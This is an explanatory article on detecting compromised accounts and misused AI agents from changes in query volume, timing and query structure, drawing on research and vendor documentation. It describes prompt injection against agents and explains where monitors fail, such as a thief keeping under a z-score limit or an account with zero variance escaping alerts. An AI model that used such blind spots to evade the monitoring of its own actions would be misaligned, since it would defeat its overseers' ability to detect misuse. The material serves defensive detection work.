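# Detecting compromised accounts and misused AI agents from changes in query volume, timing and structure

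## Accounts, agents and what counts as unusual behaviour

Behaviour-based detection is a branch of computer security in which a program keeps a description of what an account usually does, compares new activity with it, and alerts a person when the two differ by more than some limit. Security teams use it to detect the use of stolen passwords and employees who copy data they mean to take elsewhere, and now also to monitor AI agents. An agent is software in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools such as a database connection or a mail client. Agents work through accounts much as employees do, and their activity leaves similar records of query volume, timing and structure.

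Monitoring account behaviour is necessary because older defences can miss the use of a stolen credential. A credential is a password, key or token that proves to a system who is asking. The system checks the credential, then checks whether the account has permission to read the requested table or file. A thief who holds the credential passes both checks, because the permissions belong to the account and not to whoever is using it. A sales manager who is allowed to open any customer record is also allowed to open all of them in one afternoon, so a system that checks only permissions would not flag a thief who did this with the manager's account.

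Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches. Excluding those that came from error or insider misuse, 13% began with credential abuse and 31% with the exploitation of software flaws. CIS's *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR* cites another figure from the same research: 39% of breaches involved credential abuse at some stage. The 39% figure is more relevant to behaviour monitoring, because an intruder who enters through a software flaw and then obtains a password is using an account with past activity to compare against.

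### What a log records

A log is a list of events, one per line. The most useful fields are the account's identity, the time, the query, and the number of rows returned. Salesforce, whose software holds companies' customer records, keeps several such logs. *ListViewEvent* tracks when users open lists of records. *ApiEvent* covers read-only queries made through Salesforce's programming interfaces, where integrations and agents mostly appear. It leaves out calls from the Salesforce mobile app, so a baseline built on it will not include that activity.

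Row counts can also be misleading. Snowflake, a cloud database company, warns in its documentation that its column for rows produced does not always match the logical number of rows a query affected. It recommends other columns, including the one that counts rows written to the result.

The identity field names an account, which is not quite the same as a person. Turcotte, Kent and Hash (2017) released about 90 days of logs from Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. In *Unified Host and Network Data Set*, they caution that a user name identifies an account only together with its domain. The Administrator account on one computer, for example, probably has nothing to do with the Administrator account on another. Their logs also include both people's accounts and accounts that belong to machines. An AI agent may serve a whole department under a single account, or it may act for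 one employee using an access token, a credential that lets one program act in another on an account's behalf. In the second case, the employee's name can appear on queries that the employee never chose.

### Five reasons why behaviour changes

The baseline is a statistical description of past behaviour. Drift is any departure from that baseline, whether the cause is malicious or legitimate.

Someone who steals a credential does not know the account owner's habits and usually has no reason to imitate them, so the hours, the device and the records viewed tend to change at the same time. An insider is harder to spot because the person, laptop and working hours stay the same and only the purpose is new. The likeliest signs are then changes in query volume and in which records the insider chooses.

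Prompt injection is text placed in what an agent reads so that the agent follows it as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that the problem arises because language models predict the next piece of text and have no built-in boundary between instructions and data. He calls such a system an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a privileged program that an outsider can trick into using its privileges for them. These attacks are hard to spot in a log because no credential is stolen and the usual software signs in from the usual place. However, there may be a change in the agent's tool calls, which are its individual requests to databases, programs and services. David C advises developers to log these calls, know what normal operation looks like, and watch for failed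 calls in particular, since an attacker will probably need several tries.

An agent's behaviour can also drift because the agent has been repurposed, meaning that someone is using it, with or without permission, for different work from that on which its baseline was learned. A support agent that a team has started using for sales forecasts will read new tables at new times, and the new use may be fully authorised.

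Ordinary change accounts for most drift in most organisations. People get promoted, cover for colleagues, and close the books at the end of the quarter. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, simulated a large technology company's logs and built in three such changes: a product launch, a reorganisation and a holiday.

These measurements can detect drift in behaviour but can't identify its cause. Microsoft has a service that learns a baseline for each agent identity and flags, among other things, access to unfamiliar resources and spikes in sign-ins. Its documentation describes the first as a possible attempt to reach sensitive data beyond the agent's purpose, and the second as a possible sign of an attacker's automation. Both interpretations are reasonable, but either change could also happen because a manager gave the agent more work. An administrator can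 dismiss such a finding as a "benign true positive", meaning that the behaviour did change but nobody was misusing the agent. All of these detections run offline, so they can inform an investigation but can't stop a sign-in as it happens.

### Denning's model of 1987

Dorothy Denning, then at the research institute SRI International, set out this approach in *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987), before the web existed. She hypothesised that security violations would show up as abnormal patterns in a system's audit records, so a program could find them without knowing in advance which weakness the intruder would use. Each record in her model holds a subject, an action, an object, any exception the system raised, the resources consumed and a time stamp, much like a database log today.

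Denning derived three kinds of measurement from those records. An event counter counts the events in a period, such as logins in an hour. An interval timer measures the time between two related events. A resource measure records the quantity consumed, such as pages printed. She then listed several ways to decide whether a new value is abnormal, from a fixed limit to models of event sequences and time series. The test by mean and standard deviation has lasted best. It treats a new value as abnormal if it lies more than *d* standard deviations from the mean of past values. By Chebyshev's inequality, the chance of such a value is at most 1/*d*² for any distribution with a finite variance, or 6.25% when *d* = 4. For well-behaved data, the true chance is far smaller.

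Denning liked the test because nobody has to decide beforehand what is normal. The limits come from the observations and differ from one user to the next. She also suggested that a user leaking documents might log in at unusual times, and that one trying to piece together forbidden information from a database might retrieve more records than usual.

Adoption was slow, and thirty years later Turcotte and colleagues wrote that working security tools still relied almost exclusively on fixed rules and signatures of known attacks. They explained that statistical methods produced too many false alarms and alerts that analysts could not interpret. Commercial products have since adopted statistical baselines, as the Microsoft and Salesforce examples show, but both problems remain.

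### Volume, timing and query shape as formulas

The usual measure of volume is the z-score, the distance of a value from the baseline mean in standard deviations:

z = (x − μ) / σ

Here x is today's count (of rows, say), μ is the account's past daily mean and σ is its standard deviation. Most of the judgement goes into choosing what to count. In Canale's simulation, the baselines flagged pairs never seen before and volumes far from the mean for each person, device or service, but they missed thefts that showed only as extra volume in a single log. Canale then added a baseline for each combination of account, table and hour, which caught 29 of 39 such cases. This narrower baseline helps because a large read from a rarely used table can be unusual for that table even when it barely changes the account's daily total. The simulated company's logging is perfect, so a real company should expect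 to catch a smaller share.

Timing comes in two versions. One looks at the clock. A week has 168 hours, and the program counts how many of the account's past events fell in each. If n is the count for a given hour of the week and N the total, then

p = (n + 1) / (N + 168)

estimates the share of activity that belongs to that hour, and log₂(1/p) expresses its rarity in bits. Adding one to every count keeps an hour with no past activity from getting a probability of zero. This is the plainest form of the idea. *Bayesian Models Applied to Cyber Security Anomaly Detection Problems* (2020) describes a fuller one, which models how active a user is in a given period and at what times the events fall, and treats work outside the normal schedule as anomalous.

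The other version measures the gap between one request and the next, g = tᵢ − tᵢ₋₁. A program reading a database can send requests faster than a person can click, so a run of very short gaps on a human account is suspicious. It is safer to judge g by the share of the account's own past gaps that were as short or shorter. Assuming that requests arrive at random at a steady average rate would overstate how improbable a short gap is. *Statistical Modelling of Computer Network Traffic Event Times* (2017) found that user-triggered events come in bursts even after allowing for the time of day.

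In the Los Alamos logs, Turcotte and colleagues found periodic events under users' names, often because a computer was renewing its credentials at regular intervals. Price-Williams, Heard and Turcotte (2017) therefore argue in *Detecting periodic subsequences in cyber security data* for separating automated events from human ones before building any model. Otherwise the baseline mixes the two, and automated events from a person's laptop at night hide the person's absence.

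Query shape is the structure of a query once its particular values are removed: the command, tables, columns and conditions. A request for the contact with number 17 and a request for the contact with number 42 have the same shape. A request for all contacts has another, because the condition is gone. If B is the set of shapes in the account's past and s(q) the shape of a new query q, the basic test is

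novel(q) = 1 if s(q) is not in B, and 0 otherwise

Some databases already record the structure of queries. Amazon Redshift's query log, described in AWS's *SYS_QUERY_HISTORY*, holds a short code for each query, computed without the literal values, so that repeated queries with different values share a code. For an agent, the equivalent is the name of the tool and the form of its arguments. The simplest check is whether a structure is new, though researchers have also built algorithms that grade how far it is from earlier ones. The main weakness of this approach is that new behaviour is common. *Graph link prediction in computer networks using Poisson matrix factorisation* (2020), which uses the Los Alamos data, reports that many new links between users and computers form every day in normal operation.

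### Emma Martin's afternoon

Salesforce's *Forensic Behavioral Analysis* illustrates all three signals with a single invented case. Emma Martin, an employee, normally reads customer data in a limited and predictable way. On 2 March 2026 her account suddenly reads far more, and four custom alerts go off. She is about to join another company and plans to take the data with her.

| Finding | Evidence | Signal | Risk score (of 10) |
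|---|---|---|---|
| Row spike | 4,151 rows in the day, against a mean of 99 and a deviation of 36.44 | Volume | 10 |
| Scope increase | From "My" contacts to "All" contacts | Query shape | 8 |
| View burst | 11 requests in 58.1 seconds | Timing | 8 |
| New access | First reading of Case records | Query shape | 7 |

A daily volume of 4,151 is (4,151 − 99) / 36.44, or about 111, standard deviations above the mean. If the mean and standard deviation are right, a day that far from the mean should occur at most about once in 12,000 days, even by Chebyshev's loose bound.

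Salesforce prints only an extract of the log, whose 21 entries account for 2,383 of the 4,151 rows. Those 2,383 rows alone would still give a z-score of about 63. The entries fall into two clusters. At 04:30 Universal Time, the account ran eleven queries that opened Martin's own accounts, contacts and opportunities (potential sales), in lists of 4, 5 and 25 rows. These queries returned 111 rows in total, which alone would have given a z-score of 0.3, normal for a day. At 14:31, the account ran ten more queries, nine of which returned exactly 250 rows each from lists with names like "AllContacts" and "All_Enterprise_Accounts".

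Switching from "My" to "All" changes the shape of the query by removing the condition that limits it to records Martin owns. The table and the permission stay the same, but the query can now reach all of the company's records in that table instead of a handful. The Case records are unusual for a different reason, which is that their table does not appear in her history.

The timing evidence is weaker than it looks. Eleven requests in 58.1 seconds means an average gap of just under six seconds, which someone clicking quickly through lists could produce. The printed entries are much closer together. The ten afternoon queries fall within 1.1 seconds and the eleven morning ones within 14 milliseconds, which is faster than anyone can click. The most likely explanation is that opening one page makes the software send several queries at once. The morning cluster is faster than anything in the afternoon,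 yet it does not appear among the alerts. The gap between queries is therefore only a rough guide to what a person did, and a detector has to learn what an ordinary page load looks like before it counts bursts.

Repeated queries also inflate the volume. "AllContacts" appears four times, with 250 rows each time. If those were the same 250 contacts, and the three readings of the enterprise accounts were also repeats, the afternoon entries cover 1,022 different records, not 2,272. The alert would be justified either way, but an investigator who has to say what was taken needs the number of different records.

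Martin's baseline is also very tight. With a limit of three standard deviations, a common choice, 209 rows in a day would trigger an alarm, so opening a single "All" list of 250 rows would be enough. A curious but honest colleague with the same history would trigger it too. A patient thief could stay under the limit by taking about 109 rows a day on top of her normal work. The thief would then need more than five weeks to collect that one day's surplus, but the extra rows would gradually raise the baseline if the program kept updating it. The z-score alone can't solve either problem, which is a reason to use the other signals as well.

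The article's sample code handles accounts with too few days of history separately, because a mean over a handful of days is unreliable. It also sets the z-score to zero when an account's standard deviation is zero, to avoid dividing by zero. This is a sensible way to prevent a crash, but it means that an integration that had read exactly 500 rows every day for a year could then read a million without raising this particular alert.

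To keep one episode from producing four separate alarms, Salesforce suggests merging the findings into a weighted sum:

score = w₁ × row spike + w₂ × scope increase + w₃ × view burst + w₄ × new access

It leaves the weights to the customer. With equal weights of a quarter, Martin's day scores (10 + 8 + 8 + 7) / 4 = 8.25. A row spike alone would score 2.5, so merging the findings moves a busy day on familiar records down the list, as intended. The sum treats the four findings as separate evidence, but here they largely overlap, because opening several "All" lists in a row raises the row count, widens the scope and produces a burst with the same few clicks. A newly promoted manager could trigger the same four findings on her first morning.

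A score of 8.25 also does not show who was using the account. The article first describes Martin as a departing employee and later refers to malicious actors misusing her account. The rows, hours and views are the same in both versions, so telling an insider from a thief requires a field outside the three signals. In the second version, the log would show an unfamiliar user agent, the line of text that identifies a browser and its operating system. An unfamiliar user agent does not prove theft, however, because employees also buy new laptops.

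The four alerts in the story show when the activity happened, and the company responds at once. In practice, detection can be slower. Salesforce warns that some of its built-in anomaly detections take hours, because the logs must first be sent to a central system and compared with each account's history. It recommends fixed rules, such as blocking list views above a set size, for anything that must be stopped immediately.

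### Office hours, quarter-ends and new jobs

Salesforce sorts accounts into four types. Normal users work in business hours and rarely at weekends. Power users read more than normal users do. Administrators are active throughout the week, often including weekends. Integration accounts, which connect one program to another, run steadily day and night. The time of activity is therefore stronger evidence of compromise for some account types than for others.

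Suppose an office worker's account has 2,000 past events, spread evenly over 40 working hours of the week, and an integration has 2,000 spread evenly over all 168 hours. For an event at 3 a.m. on Sunday, the formula gives a probability of 1 in 2,168 for the office worker and 1 in 168 for the integration. Now suppose a thief is equally likely to act at any hour, which also gives a probability of 1 in 168. A thief's event is then about 13 times as likely to fall in that hour as the office worker's, but only as likely as the integration's. Because the hour doesn't help distinguish a thief from the integration, anyone monitoring the integration has to rely on volume and query shape.

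Real accounts do not follow these patterns so neatly. *Peer-group Behaviour Analytics of Windows Authentications Events Using Hierarchical Bayesian Modelling* (2022) examined logins at one enterprise and found that some users kept mostly to working hours, while for others the distinction between working and non-working hours was much less clear. *A Graph Based Framework for Malicious Insider Threat Detection* (2018) notes that system accounts routinely log on at night for backups and other scheduled jobs. Agents do not fit naturally into any of the four types. An agent that answers employees' questions will be active when the employees are, one that runs on a schedule will look like an integration, and the same agent may do both.

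Even for people, a login at an unusual hour is only modest evidence that an account is compromised. *Unusual Hour for a User to Logon*, a prebuilt detection rule from the security company Elastic, runs every 15 minutes and flags logins at an hour rare for that user. Elastic rates the rule's severity as low, with a risk score of 21 out of 100, and notes in its instructions for analysts that people sometimes need to work outside business hours.

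Time zones partly explain both the rule and the low score. A thief on another continent tends to work while the owner sleeps, but an employee on a business trip produces the same pattern. The enterprise login study avoided this problem by including only employees in a single country. Martin's log has a similar problem because it records times in Universal Time and omits her location. If she works in New York, the harmless cluster logged at 04:30 on Monday happened at 23:30 on Sunday local time, and the suspicious one happened at 09:31, the start of an ordinary working day. If she works in London, the harmless cluster happened in the middle of the night and the suspicious one after lunch. A program that adds up rows by calendar date would also count Sunday night's reading towards Monday if she works in New York.

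Normal activity also varies over weeks and quarters. Salesforce expects data activity to rise at the end of every quarter and fall sharply at weekends, and it saw report downloads climb in late August and early September, ahead of the fourth quarter and large events. A baseline averaged over all days will raise alarms at each peak and allow too much activity in the troughs. The usual remedy is to compare each period with similar periods. *Recurrent Neural Network Language Models for Open Vocabulary Event-Level Cyber Anomaly Detection* (2017) notes that activity on weekends and holidays is so different that a real deployment would train a separate model for those days. The paper's experiments left those days out because the data for them contained no malicious events.

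That is harder for quarter-ends. The Salesforce example draws on 180 days of logs, which contain at most two quarter-ends, too few to estimate a useful standard deviation. More history helps, if the company kept it, and so does forecasting. Salesforce's researchers have built a model called Moirai, pretrained on time series, which takes an account's hourly counts from several logs and predicts the next ones, allowing for weekly, monthly and yearly cycles. Salesforce still suggests using Denning's test for alerts, in which activity has to exceed the expected value by some number of standard deviations, but the expected value now changes with the calendar.

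Role changes don't follow a cycle that the program can learn. When an accountant moves to the sales team, the old baseline no longer fits, and everything about the new job looks like drift. Salesforce suggests either resetting the baseline or checking the account against the pattern expected of its new role. A reset is simple, but it starts a warm-up period when the program is still observing the account and its alerts deserve little trust. Novelty alerts are the least reliable during this period. Salesforce's own chart of first-time access to records shows many hot spots in the early months simply because there was less history to compare with. Checking against the role avoids the warm-up period, provided that enough people share the role and that somebody told the security team about the move.

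## Recognising a query never seen before: experiments on database logs

A program that checks an account against its role needs a description of the queries people in that role send. Query shape works well for this because employees and software mostly repeat the same kinds of query with different names and dates. The program reduces each query to a fingerprint, a compact record of its shape, and stores the fingerprints that an account or role has produced.

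### From query to fingerprint

Most business databases accept queries in SQL, a language in which a query lists the columns to return (SELECT), the tables that hold them (FROM) and the conditions that rows must meet (WHERE). Suppose a sales assistant's account regularly sends this one:

```
SELECT name, email FROM customers
WHERE region = 'North' AND joined > '2026-11-01'
```

A parser, which splits text into its grammatical parts, separates the values from the names of tables and columns. The program then replaces each value with a placeholder and evens out spacing and capitals:

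```
select name, email from customers where region = ? and joined > ?
```

Finally, the program looks for this text in the stored set. If the assistant changes North to South and November to October, the fingerprint stays the same. The next query has a different fingerprint, because it adds a column and drops a condition:

```
SELECT name, email, card_number FROM customers
WHERE joined > '2026-11-01'
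```

Researchers choose how much of a query's detail its fingerprint keeps. Jivani, Maheshwari and Sarawagi (2025), in *Reliable Answers for Recurring Questions*, remove only the values, because they want to reuse old queries as templates for language models that write SQL. Li, Mimno and Jo (2026), in *Are LLMs Overkill for Databases?*, also replace the names of tables and columns, because they want to count how many different query structures SQL users need. This would work poorly for detecting misuse, because a query that reads the payroll could have the same fingerprint as one that reads the customer list.

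Removing values also hides how much data a query can return. SQL's LIMIT clause caps the number of rows returned, but the templates of Jivani and colleagues replace that number with a placeholder, so a request for ten rows looks identical to a request for ten million.

### Three levels of detail

Kamra, Terzi and Bertino (2007), in *Detecting anomalous access patterns in relational databases*, tested how much detail a detector needs. Their fingerprint has five fields: the command, the tables and columns that the query returns, and the tables and columns in its conditions. It leaves out the values and the comparison signs. They filled in the fields at three levels of detail. The table shows each level for the assistant's query in a database with two tables, customers and orders.

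| Level | What it records | The assistant's query |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse | Total numbers of tables and columns | Select; returns 2 columns of 1 table; conditions on 2 columns of 1 table |
| Medium | Number of columns for each table | Select; returns 2 columns of customers and 0 of orders; conditions on 2 of customers and 0 of orders |
| Fine | Yes or no for every column | Select; returns name and email; conditions on region and joined |

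If the assistant requested card numbers instead of email addresses, only the fine record would change. The coarse record would stay the same even if the assistant queried two columns of another table.

Many databases attach permissions to roles, such as "sales" or "payroll", and give each user one or more of them. Where the log shows the role, Kamra and colleagues train a naive Bayes classifier, a program that estimates which role most probably sent a query. It picks the role *r* with the largest value of

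P(r) × P(a₁ | r) × P(a₂ | r) × … × P(aₙ | r)

P(r) is the role's share of past queries, and each P(aᵢ | r) is the share of that role's queries with feature aᵢ, for example "returns two columns of customers". The method is called "naive" because it multiplies the shares as if the features were independent, which they rarely are. The detector raises an alarm if the most probable role differs from the one the user signed in under.

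A feature that a role has never used would make the whole product zero, however well everything else fitted. Kamra and colleagues avoid this by mixing in the feature's share *q* of all training queries:

P(a | r) = (n + mq) / (N + m)

Here *n* of the role's *N* queries have the feature, and *m* sets the weight of the general share. The experiments used *m* = 100. If none of the sales role's 1,000 queries touched the payroll table but 5% of all queries did, the estimate is 5 / 1,100, or about 0.45%. A payroll query from a salesperson therefore counts heavily against the sales role but doesn't rule it out.

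This classifier differs from a lookup in a set of fingerprints because it always assigns a query to one of the known roles. It therefore raises no alarm for a query unlike anything in the log if the user's own role is the nearest match, but it does raise one for a common query that comes from the wrong role.

### What the experiments found

The real data were 8,368 queries that eight applications sent to a Microsoft SQL Server database with 130 tables and 1,201 columns. About nine in ten were SELECT queries. The log had no roles, so Kamra and colleagues treated each application as a role. They also had no attack data, so they made anomalies by changing the role label on normal queries. They trained on nine tenths of the data and tested on the remaining tenth, repeating this until they had tested every tenth.

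| Level | Missed anomalies | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 2.6% | 19.2% |
| Medium | 2.4% | 17.1% |
| Fine | 2.4% | 17.9% |

The miss rates are low, but even the best false-alarm rate means about 1,430 false alarms on 8,368 legitimate queries. Kamra and colleagues suggest that the cause may be a peculiar data set or the large number of features at the medium and fine levels. The number of features can't be the main reason, because the coarse level has only five and did worst.

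Counting tables and columns worked almost as well as recording which ones they were, which is also surprising. Eight applications with separate code probably differ a great deal in how they build queries, more than eight colleagues in one office would. On a synthetic database with four roles and an adjustable overlap between their habits, the fine level had the fewest errors of both kinds.

The relabelled queries imitate one kind of misuse well, in which somebody uses a stolen sales account to do what only payroll staff normally do. They do not represent an insider who sends the usual queries for their role but collects more data with them. Kamra and colleagues left analysing the amount of data to future work.

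For databases without roles, Kamra and colleagues used clustering algorithms to group similar queries, then assigned each user to the group containing most of that user's past queries. They argue that if every user had a separate profile, a very active user's profile would fit past queries too closely and raise false alarms, while an occasional user's would be too general and miss anomalies.

They compared two such algorithms. K-means places the centre of a group at the average of its members, whereas k-centers uses actual queries as centres and tries to keep the farthest member close. They then tried two ways of raising alarms. One reused the naive Bayes classifier, with groups in place of roles. The other measured a query's distance *d* from its group's centre and calculated

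Z = 0.6745 × (d − median) / MAD

where MAD is the median absolute deviation, the typical distance of a value from the median. They flagged a query if Z was above 1.5 or below −1.5. That limit is strict, since about 13% of normally distributed values would exceed it.

On synthetic data, the classifier raised very few false alarms with either algorithm, and it missed fewer anomalies with k-means. The distance test did poorly. Kamra and colleagues explain that a relabelled query is still an ordinary query, so it does not lie far from the others. When they generated anomalies at random instead, the distance test missed fewer of them as users' habits became more specific. The choice between the two tests therefore depends on whether the intruder is expected to behave like another employee.

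### Same structure, different rows

Mathew, Petropoulos and colleagues (2010), in *A Data-Centric Approach to Insider Attack Detection in Database Systems*, object that the structure of a query is a poor guide to what the user wants. In their example, one query selects products that cost exactly 100 and weigh more than 80, and another selects products that cost more than 100 and weigh exactly 80. The two queries return different products, yet they match in all five of Kamra's fields at every level. Conversely, adding a condition that the product's name must not be empty changes a query's structure, but the query still returns the same rows if every product has a name.

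A fingerprint that keeps the comparison signs would distinguish the two product queries. The objection still applies to queries that differ only in a number, because every fingerprint that removes values treats them as the same query.

Mathew and colleagues instead build profiles from the rows a query returns. For each numeric column, they record the minimum, maximum, mean, median and standard deviation. For each text column, they record the number of values and the number of distinct values. The summary has the same length however many rows the query returns. They tested the method on the database of a working graduate-admissions system, where each summary contained 1,638 numbers, and compared it with Kamra's fingerprints.

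Both approaches could detect a user acting in someone else's role. With the best algorithm for each pair of roles, profiles of query structure were right 88% to 96% of the time, and profiles of query results were right 95.5% to 99% of the time. Mathew and colleagues then created harder anomalies by changing operators and constants in normal queries, such as replacing an AND with an OR, so that the fields Kamra's method uses stayed much the same while the returned rows changed.

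| Test | Structure: detected | Structure: false alarms | Results: detected | Results: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the centre of past queries | 18–26% | 12–16% | 84% | 10.5% |
| Any single statistic more than 3 standard deviations from its mean | 0–18% | 0–5% | 87% | 22.6% |

The gap in detection is large, but the comparison is somewhat unfair to the structure-based method, because a fingerprint that keeps AND and OR would have caught the example with the altered operator. The alternative's false alarms are a serious weakness, and testing many statistics at once may explain some of them. If a query fills 50 of the 1,638 places, and each statistic is normal and independent, at least one will fall more than three standard deviations from its mean by chance about 13% of the time.

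Suppose the sales assistant's query normally returns about 40 rows, with a standard deviation of 12, because it covers only customers who joined recently. A thief using the account changes the date to 1 January 1900 and retrieves all 60,000 customers in the region. The query's fingerprint is unchanged, so the lookup finds nothing new. Kamra's five fields are also unchanged, so the classifier picks the usual role and raises no alarm.

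The summary of results does change, because it counts the values in each text column, and the counts for names and email addresses rise from about 40 to 60,000. The summary would be less reliable if the query returned only order totals, because numeric columns contribute no count and the mean and median of 60,000 totals may be close to those of 40. Mathew and colleagues also tried summarising only the first 20 rows to save time. Their test of single statistics still caught 87% of the altered queries, but in the assistant's case this shortcut would record 20 rows both times and hide the theft's volume.

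The simplest remedy is to keep a baseline of row counts for each fingerprint. The thief's query then has a z-score of (60,000 − 40) / 12, or about 5,000. *Anomaly Detection Techniques for the Protection of Database Systems Against Insider Threats*, a Purdue University doctoral thesis, starts from the same gap in existing detectors, which could recognise unusual tables and columns but not an increase in the amount of data retrieved. Commercial products now measure this. According to Oracle's *Audit Vault and Database Firewall FAQ*, customers can record how many rows a SELECT query returns and set alerts for attempts to take data out.

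Structure still has the advantage that its fingerprint is available before the query runs, so the database can refuse the query outright. The database can count rows only once it has begun to produce them, when it can at best stop partway. Profiles of results also become outdated as the data grow. Mathew and colleagues set this problem aside by assuming that the database does not change.

### How many new shapes to expect

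A detector that flags every new fingerprint will also flag legitimate queries. The Good–Turing method estimates how many from the log.

Suppose a log holds N queries and one more arrives. The newcomer has an unseen shape exactly when its shape occurs once among all N + 1 queries. If the order of the queries does not matter, each of them is equally likely to be the one that came last. The chance of a new shape is therefore the share of queries whose shape occurs only once, and in a long log one extra query barely alters that share. This gives

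P(next shape is new) ≈ n₁ / N

where n₁ is the number of shapes seen exactly once. With 400 such shapes in 10,000 queries, about 4% of the next queries will be new. An account that sends 5,000 queries a day would produce roughly 200 alerts daily with nobody misusing it.

The estimate depends on how many shapes appear only once, not on the total number of shapes. In a fixed application, nearly all shapes recur because programmers wrote the queries in advance. If an invoicing program has 60 queries and only three, used at year end, appear only once in 10,000 logged queries, the estimate is 0.03%. A new shape from that program deserves attention, though it may mean that the company installed a new version. An upgrade breaks the assumption about order because all the new queries start on the same day.

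Business analysis is more varied. Marcus, Tao and colleagues, in *Survivorship Bias in Industrial Database Workloads*, gathered figures for eight database vendors and found that the median share of queries repeated within a week ranged from 58% to 75%. Dashboards and regular reports explain much of the repetition. The vendors whose databases took longest to start an unfamiliar query had customers who repeated queries the most, possibly because people avoid slow queries. If so, moving to a faster database could increase the number of new query shapes even if the staff and their work stay the same.

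An agent that writes its own SQL composes a query for each question, so its queries don't come from a fixed list. The closest evidence from a single company comes from Jivani and colleagues, who obtained the questions that executives at a large bank had sent to its database administrators. When they grouped the corresponding queries by template, 30% belonged to a template that occurred only once. By the Good–Turing estimate, about 30% of the next queries would have a new template. These questions came from people, but companies now use agents to turn such questions into SQL.

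Li and colleagues collected 20,489 queries for 376 databases, including some from benchmarks and 2,112 written with the help of a Claude model. With table and column names removed, 4,099 of the queries (20%) had a structure that occurred only once. Restoring the names could not lower this rate, because a structure that is unique without names remains unique with them. The rate may be lower in everyday work, because office workers repeat questions more often than benchmark authors do.

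### What logs from agents contain

Studies of agents' own queries support the expectation of more novelty, with some qualifications. In *RelAgent* (2026), an agent wrote SQL to prepare data for 32 prediction tasks, and no two of the 264 queries in its selected programs were identical. This result overstates the novelty a detector would face, because the tasks differed and the comparison counted queries as different even if only their values differed.

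*Supporting Our AI Overlords* (Liu, Ponnapalli and colleagues, 2025) reports 44 attempts by OpenAI's o3 model at tasks that required combining information from two databases. The attempts took 12.67 SQL queries on average. In each attempt, the agent explored tables or columns about seven times on average and tried to answer the whole question only 1.26 times. Much of a legitimate agent's work therefore resembles what a thief does in an unfamiliar database. Hints about where to find the relevant data cut the average to 10.38 queries, so better instructions alone can change an agent's normal query volume.

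In another experiment, Liu and colleagues had a smaller model attempt each task 50 times and broke the resulting queries into the steps a database would take to run them. Distinct steps often made up less than 10% to 20% of the total, so a query can be new even when its parts have been seen before. For agents, this favours something like Kamra's medium level, which records the tables and the number of columns but not how the agent arranged the query.

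The largest log comes from web search. *Agentic Search in the Wild* (Ning, Long and colleagues, 2026) studied 14.44 million requests that agents sent to a research search service between June and December 2025. Of the distinct queries, 38.38% occurred once, 15.51% two or three times, and 46.11% at least four times, so the average distinct query occurred at least 2.5 times. The Good–Turing rate, which divides the number of queries that occurred once by all requests rather than by distinct queries, was therefore at most about 15%.

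So agents often repeat themselves, at least when many share one service. Ning and colleagues found the most repetition in fact-finding sessions, where it increased as the session went on. Search requests also have almost no structure to fingerprint. With the text removed, every request is the same call to the same tool, so the rate of new shapes falls to nearly zero however unusual the searches are.

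When an agent's normal rate of new queries is well above zero, a sudden rise in that rate can be more useful than any single new query. If 4% of an agent's queries are usually new, a day with 500 queries should bring about 20 new ones, with a standard deviation of 4.4 if the queries are independent. A count of 35 would be more than three standard deviations above the expected 20. In practice the limit has to be looser, because one unfamiliar task can produce a dozen new query shapes in a row.

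### Allow-lists in current databases

Oracle sells the lookup method as SQL Firewall, which runs inside its database. An administrator first has it record a user's normal queries, with symbols in place of the values, then reviews the record and generates an allow-list of the statements the user may send. The list can also restrict the network address, program and operating-system user from which the account connects. This can expose a thief who sends normal queries from the wrong computer, though the software checks the connection only at the start of a session.

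From then on, SQL Firewall immediately logs every statement that does not match, whether it blocks the statement or, as it does by default, lets it proceed. Oracle describes a mismatch as either a possible attack or a new statement from an authorised user, and administrators can add legitimate statements from the violation log to the list. The method depends on a recording period free of intrusions, because the queries of an intruder who is already active may end up on the list unless the reviewer notices them. Kamra and colleagues made the same assumption about the training data in their experiments.

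Oracle expects few violations once the recording is thorough, which is reasonable for a fixed application. But blocking new queries from an agent that writes SQL would stop many legitimate tasks. Liu and colleagues report an average of 12.67 queries per task. If each query independently had a 4% chance of being new, a task of that length would have about a 60% chance (0.96 to the power 12.67) of finishing without a violation. At the bank's rate of 30%, the chance would be about 1%. New shapes tend to cluster in the same tasks, so more tasks would finish than these figures suggest, though many would still be blocked.

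Companies can avoid the problem by not letting agents write SQL. Microsoft's *What questions will you ask your data agent?* (2026) describes Data API builder, which gives agents five shared tools for creating, reading, updating and deleting data, and rejects SQL generated from ordinary language. An agent limited to five tools soon uses every form of request available to it, so new forms become rare again. But a thief, or an agent following an injected instruction, would have to use the same tools, so the evidence of misuse would be in the tools' arguments, the order of the calls and the number of rows returned.

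## Why most alerts about rare misuse are false

A detector can be right about almost every event and still raise mostly false alarms. Whether it measures row counts, hours or query fingerprints, it processes far more legitimate activity than misuse, so even a small error rate on legitimate activity can produce more alerts than the misuse does. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Stefan Axelsson calculated how small that error rate has to be.

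### Precision from three rates

Precision is the share of alerts that point to real misuse. It depends on three other numbers. The base rate *b* is the share of all events that are misuse, recall *r* is the share of misuse that raises an alert, and the false-alarm rate *f* is the share of legitimate events that raise one. Out of *N* events, *bN* are misuse and produce *rbN* alerts. The other (1 − *b*)*N* are legitimate and produce *f*(1 − *b*)*N* alerts. Dividing the true alerts by all alerts cancels *N* and gives a form of Bayes' theorem:

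precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

Axelsson imagined an office with a couple of dozen users whose computers write a million audit records a day. He assumed two intrusions a day, each leaving ten records, a figure he based on an earlier study of the traces that intrusions leave in logs. That is twenty records in a million, so *b* = 0.00002.

| Recall | False-alarm rate | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Precision |
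|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 100,000 | 20 | 10 | 67% |
| 70% | 1 in 100,000 | 14 | 10 | 58% |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 20 | 1,000 | 2% |
| 70% | 1 in 1,000 | 14 | 1,000 | 1.4% |

The detector in the third row catches every intrusion and wrongly flags only 0.1% of legitimate records, yet 98% of its alerts are false. Recall matters much less than the false-alarm rate here. To reach 90% precision with 70% recall, the office would need a false-alarm rate of about 1.6 in a million.

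The same imbalance makes overall accuracy a useless measure. A program that never raised an alert would classify 99.998% of the records correctly but detect no misuse.

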